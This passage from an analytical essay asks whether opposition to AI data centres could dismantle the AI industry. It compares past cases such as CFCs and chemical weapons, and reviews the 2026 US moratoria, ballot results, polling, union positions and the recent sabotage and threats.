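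Germany dismantled its nuclear industry by closing all 17 of its working reactors between 2011 and 2023. It replaced their output mainly with wind and solar power, but burned more coal than it otherwise would have. This shows that a rich democracy can scrap expensive equipment that still works. Other countries, especially China, kept building reactors.

World production of ozone-destroying chemicals was still growing when governments signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987. The treaty at first required rich countries only to halve their production of CFCs, the main group. Later versions banned production from 1996 in rich countries and from 2010 in poorer ones. DuPont, the largest producer, had been working on replacements it could sell instead. Unlike hidden AI chips, illegal CFC production can be detected by measuring the air. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had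 been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell after the Chinese government cracked down.

Chemical weapons are the clearest case of dismantling by treaty. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, have destroyed more than 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States finished last, in 2023, eleven years after the final deadline. These weapons were easier to give up because armies had others, and many officers had long doubted the value of gas, which can drift back over the troops who release it. Small stocks are easy to hide. Syria joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes, but its forces used the nerve agent sarin again in 2017.

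| | What went | Substitute | How visible cheating was | Whether it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textile machines, 1811–1817 | About 1,000 knitting frames and some mill machinery | Hand work, at higher cost | Very, since frames stood in workshops and mills | No |
| US nuclear power | New reactors, but not existing ones | Coal and gas | Very | About thirty years |
| Ozone-depleting chemicals | Nearly all production of CFCs | New chemicals, often from the same companies | Visible in the air after a few years | Yes, so far |
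| Chemical weapons | All declared stocks | Other weapons | Large stocks visible, small ones hardly | Mostly |

None of these cases closely resembles dismantling the AI industry while it is growing. The ozone treaty is the closest of the successes, because production was rising and many countries had to act together. But it replaced one ingredient in refrigerators and spray cans, and most shoppers never noticed. Opponents of AI are in a position more like that of the Luddites, who faced a profitable industry that the government wanted to protect. Krueger's plan would require governments to treat AI chips as they treated CFCs, though they currently have about as much reason to protect the AI industry as Parliament had to protect the mills.

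### New York's moratorium

Some governments in the United States have begun to side with the protesters. On 4 June 2026, New York's legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would stop state permits for a year for new data centres of 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul issued a narrower executive order on 14 July, before she received the bill. Its threshold is 50 megawatts, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs data center moratorium executive order* (2026).

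Hochul's order made New York the first state with a moratorium, but the order is mild. It lasts up to a year while officials study the effects of data centres, and it exempts applications the state had already accepted as complete. The governor's press release, reproduced in WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, says that building may resume once the new standards are final. The release also promotes Empire AI, a programme she launched to do AI research for the public good. Hochul evidently wants to get better terms from the industry rather than to end it.

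Governor Hochul has not yet signed the legislature's bill. She has until the end of the year to do so, according to *Gonzalez urges Hochul to sign broader data center bill* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1. On 2 December the bill had not yet reached her, as Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough*. State senator Kristen Gonzalez has toured New York to build support for the bill. The state's Business Council opposes it, partly because it would make some data centres buy increasing amounts of renewable electricity. Existing data centres will keep running even if Hochul signs.

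Maine's governor, Janet Mills, vetoed a state moratorium on data centres, according to MultiState, a company that follows state laws. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican who had long courted data centres, paused new connections to the grid until the state had completed an audit, according to Ginny Hogan's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026) in Jacobin. In November voters in Georgia, Ohio and Texas elected Democratic governors who had promised moratoria but have not yet had the chance to introduce them, as Mansoor (2026) reported in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*.

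### What the local votes decided

On election day in November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 measures on data centres, and 40 went against data centres, according to Montminy (2026) in *Data Centers on the Ballot*. Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, writes in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026) that voters rejected new data centres in 46 of 47 local referenda in the November elections. His figure comes from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, and includes every measure decided between January and 13 November (McCauley 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*).

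On 1 December voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, allowed their city to issue up to $55 billion in bonds for a data centre that was already under construction (Platt 2026, *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town*). McCauley lists this as two measures, so the total is now 46 of 49. Hollis in Maine votes on a 180-day moratorium on 8 December, and Mandan in North Dakota votes on a ban on 15 December.

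Neither exception was a simple vote for data centres. The Clarksville ballot concerned only how to pay for the project. In Harwood, North Dakota, the one place that went against the trend in November, voters rejected stricter reviews for all large developments by 325 to 105. The proposal would not have affected the large data centre that the city had already approved (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*).

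Many of the 46 votes on the other side also had limited effect. Montminy sorts the year's 50 known measures into 24 bans and moratoria, 10 advisory questions, 9 votes on particular projects and 7 changes to approval or zoning rules. The advisory votes are not binding, and many of the bans apply only above 25 megawatts, so they still allow smaller sites. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that nine Ohio towns banned data centres in November, four of them only above that threshold. The bans did not affect the state's more than 200 existing data centres.

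The places that voted were not typical either. *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers* (Byrne, 2026) reports that residents' petitions had put 31 of the first 38 measures on the ballot, so most of these towns already had organised opponents. *The Midterms' Biggest Loser is a Political Lesson* (Slade, Stockton and colleagues, 2026) counted about 266,000 votes, 77% of them for restrictions. That margin is decisive, but it comes from a tiny part of the American electorate. An attempt to ban data centres above 25 megawatts throughout Ohio failed to collect the 413,487 signatures it needed by July, though its backers hope to try again in 2027.

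### The national moratorium and the president

The national moratorium that Bernie Sanders proposed in March has gained allies but has not become law. In mid-November a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for a national halt to new AI data centres, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). After his party's midterm losses, the Republican senator Josh Hawley also urged his colleagues to back a moratorium before they lost control of the Senate, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026).

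The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed will lapse. Sanders and his allies would then have to reintroduce theirs. Congress has so far paid more attention to electricity costs. In September the House passed a measure to protect households from data centres' energy costs, but the Democratic senator Martin Heinrich blocked it because he thought it too weak, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrat blocks House-passed bill to shield Americans*.

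Donald Trump has consistently supported data centre construction. In July 2025 he ordered federal agencies to speed up permits for data centres, as part of a plan to beat China in AI. In March 2026, as complaints about electricity prices grew, he had large technology companies pledge to pay for the power their data centres need. In September, *Elected Officials Are Facing a Reckoning Over Their Collusion with Big AI*, an article in the magazine *In These Times*, still called him "resolutely pro data center". If he vetoed a moratorium, Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override him. A national moratorium is therefore unlikely before he leaves office in January 2029, unless he changes his mind.

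### How much construction the protests have stopped

Campaigners often say that local opposition stopped or delayed $156 billion worth of data center projects in 2025. The estimate comes from Data Center Watch, a research project of the AI security company 10a Labs. *The data center backlash that's uniting America* (2026), an article by Nick Engelfried, rounds it to "over $150 billion" and describes the projects as stalled or defeated.

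Those two words cover very different outcomes. In Data Center Watch's report on the second quarter of 2025, about three-quarters of the affected projects by value were only delayed and may still open. A company that has lost one site may also build on another. The total is the sum of what developers said they would spend over several years, and developers sometimes propose the same data centre in several places to see which will offer the best terms. So $156 billion better measures how much trouble the protesters caused than the value of computing that will never exist.

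The sum is about a fifth of what the five biggest spenders plan to invest in 2026. If local opposition blocked a fifth of all new AI computing worldwide, and the world's stock would otherwise double in a year, doubling would take about 14 months instead of 12. That would be a longer delay than Anthropic achieved with its six-week pause, but it would not stop AI.

### What people object to

Pollsters mostly ask about a data centre near the person's home, the question most likely to get a "no". Hogan cites surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, in which opposition to local data centres rose from 49% of Americans in March 2026 to 61% in July. An August poll by Heatmap Pro, an energy research service, found 75% opposed, including more than six in ten who were strongly opposed. In NBC's exit poll for the November elections, about three-quarters of voters opposed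 data centres in their communities, according to Mansoor.

Slade and colleagues write that 70% of Americans "disapprove of data centers", citing a Gallup poll from March. They add that 72% gave reasons to do with the environment or quality of life. But Gallup had asked a much narrower question, about data centres in people's own area. People can object to having something nearby without wanting it abolished, as most do with prisons and motorways.

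Local objections dominate the campaigns too. Trapnell lists water, electricity, land, noise and pressure on the local grid. Seth Gladstone of Food and Water Watch, which supported New York's bill, told Engelfried that nobody wants to pay far more for electricity or run short of water. Better rules could remove many of these complaints, and some of the people who voted against a data centre in 2026 might then accept it. People who feared superintelligence would have no reason to change their minds, because the data centre would still contain the same chips.

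Trapnell cites an October 2026 poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. A statewide ban goes further than asking for them to be built somewhere else, but the poll did not measure support for a permanent ban or for closing existing data centres.

Opposition to AI itself is also common, though it has different sources. In a June 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. People can worry about AI and still want to use it, so this does not show that they want to stop it. Huq mentions that two-thirds of Americans have a negative view of AI companies. Shobita Parthasarathy, a policy professor whom Mansoor interviewed, thinks that blocking data centres has given people a tangible way to fight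 back against the industry's power. If she is right, cleaner generators would not win everyone over.

Support for restricting superintelligence looks strong as well. In autumn 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such restrictions, surveyed 2,000 American adults. It found that 64% thought developers should not create superhuman AI until they could show that it was safe and controllable, or should never create it. The institute chose the questions, and most respondents had probably not thought about what they would lose under a ban. Still, the survey is the best evidence that Yudkowsky and Soares's proposal could win public support. It is weaker evidence of support for Krueger's, because people can oppose stronger AI and still want to keep the AI they have.

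Surveys on degrowth give mixed results that depend on the wording. When Stefan Drews and Jeroen van den Bergh surveyed about 1,000 Spaniards, most thought economic growth was compatible with protecting the environment, while about a third wanted governments to ignore growth or stop pursuing it. Dario Krpan, Jason Hickel and colleagues later found that most people in British and American samples supported degrowth policies when given a description of them, but far fewer supported degrowth when given only the word. Public services and shorter working hours are popular, so a description that includes them may attract people who would reject the smaller economy that comes with them.

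None of these surveys included a question on whether governments should shut down working data centres or close the factories that make advanced chips. Some protesters want to go further than a local ban. At a rally in Ypsilanti, Michigan, in August 2026, residents chanted that they did not want the planned data centre there or anywhere. But Stephanie Jordan, one of the organisers, and Mary Armas, a high school student, wrote in the magazine In These Times, "We are not afraid of AI or technology", and said they objected to the version the companies were selling. The movement against data centres is much larger than the one for dismantling, and its members would probably split over a proposal to take away the AI tools they use.

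### Construction unions and other workers

Workers already disagree about data centres, because the jobs that AI creates and the jobs it threatens mostly belong to different people. Electricians, pipefitters and other building workers have gained the most. Data centres now account for 2.3% of American construction spending, according to Hogan, and spending on them has more than quadrupled since 2020. About a third of the work on them is unionised, roughly three times the construction industry's average.

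In May 2026 the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers asked its members to lobby Congress against any ban on building data centres. In March, North America's Building Trades Unions, a federation, had announced partnerships with OpenAI, Meta and the investment company BlackRock. In April it signed a labour agreement with OpenAI and Oracle for a huge site in Michigan, where about 700 union members were soon at work. Some unions report doubling their intake of apprentices. Hogan notes that unions have an interest in making the boom sound good for workers, but it has created jobs for their members.

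Office workers, writers and customer service staff have more to lose than the building trades and are less united. Hollywood's writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI, and won limits on how studios could use it but not a ban. In July 2025 the American Federation of Teachers accepted money from Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. Neither union was trying to close data centres.

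Hogan sees a chance for building workers to join the opponents, because AI companies facing so much hostility need the unions' support and might offer better safety or a share of the profits in return. Such a deal would give the unions more power but also tie them more closely to the industry. A union with a share of OpenAI's profits would have a strong reason to oppose dismantling the company.

The building trades would need other work before they supported a moratorium. Building power lines and housing takes many of the same skills, and a government could fund both with some of the money it now gives up in tax breaks for data centres. Dismantling data centres would provide less work, because removing chips from a building takes far fewer people than constructing it and would soon be finished. Opponents of coal mining met the same problem when they promised miners jobs in other industries,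 because those jobs often turned out to be far away or worse paid.

### Why local refusals are not enough

Huq welcomes the local votes but thinks they miss the main danger. He argues that AI companies have borrowed so heavily that they can profit only by selling their products at enormous scale, most likely as a cheap substitute for office workers. If they succeed, income moves from workers to owners. Most democracies tax profits and investments more lightly than wages, so governments would also have less money to help people who lost their jobs. If the companies fail, he expects them to ask for a rescue like the bank rescues of 2008–09, and the public would take over the losses.

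He supports this with an estimate that American AI investment will total $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032. He also cites "more than $500 million" of debt, but he must mean billion, since the Forbes article he links to is about a half-trillion-dollar gamble. His argument depends on the larger figure, because no government would rescue an industry because of $500 million in debt.

Neither outcome depends on where a data centre stands, because a town that keeps one out still has residents who may lose their jobs and whose pension funds own shares in the companies. Huq therefore wants the opposition to grow beyond the local level. He thinks that Washington will block federal action for now, but that states can meanwhile make technology companies bear more of the social cost of their investments, as a step towards national rules. He is concerned with who pays for AI, so his argument leads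 to taxes and regulation and does not require dismantling technology companies or their computing infrastructure.

Local governments can also lose to larger institutions. In Ypsilanti the township board passed a six-month moratorium on large electrical works, and the water board said it would not supply data centres for up to a year. The University of Michigan then confirmed that it would build its data centre anyway, for use in nuclear weapons research.

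Local campaigns against data centres could still lead to broader restrictions. Within about a year they have made data centres an issue in national elections, and politicians who had welcomed the industry now compete to restrain it. Opposition to nuclear power also began largely with particular sites, and in Germany it ended with a national decision to close every reactor. But that took about forty years and two major accidents abroad, at Chernobyl and Fukushima. If AI methods keep improving at close to their present rate, a campaign that took forty years would succeed far too late to control AI through its hardware.

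### Sabotage and threats

A few people have tried to stop AI or computing by force instead. In the early 1980s a French group that opposed computers attacked the offices of several companies around Toulouse. It destroyed equipment and apparently injured nobody, but French businesses went on buying computers. Kaczynski's bombs killed three people while the personal computer and the internet were spreading across the world.

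More recent attacks have had no more effect on AI. In January 2026 arsonists cut off electricity to about 45,000 households in south-west Berlin, some for more than four days in freezing weather. A far-left group claimed responsibility and listed AI's energy use among its complaints. The outage hurt residents, including the old and the sick, rather than AI developers. The German government offered a €1 million reward for information, and later that month parliament passed a law to protect critical infrastructure.

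Threats against AI companies have also failed to slow them. In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside their offices after a report that a man once involved with the protest group Stop AI might want to hurt them. The group said it had broken with him and was committed to non-violence. In April 2026 someone tried to set fire to the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nobody was hurt, OpenAI continued its work, and campaigners for a pause condemned the attack.

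Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centres in the Gulf did far more damage than any activist has done, yet AI companies elsewhere kept training new models. Any sabotage activists could manage would disrupt the industry even less, and it would give governments a reason to watch peaceful opponents more closely. Residents' petitions and planning objections have delayed far more computing than sabotage by activists has, without hurting anyone.
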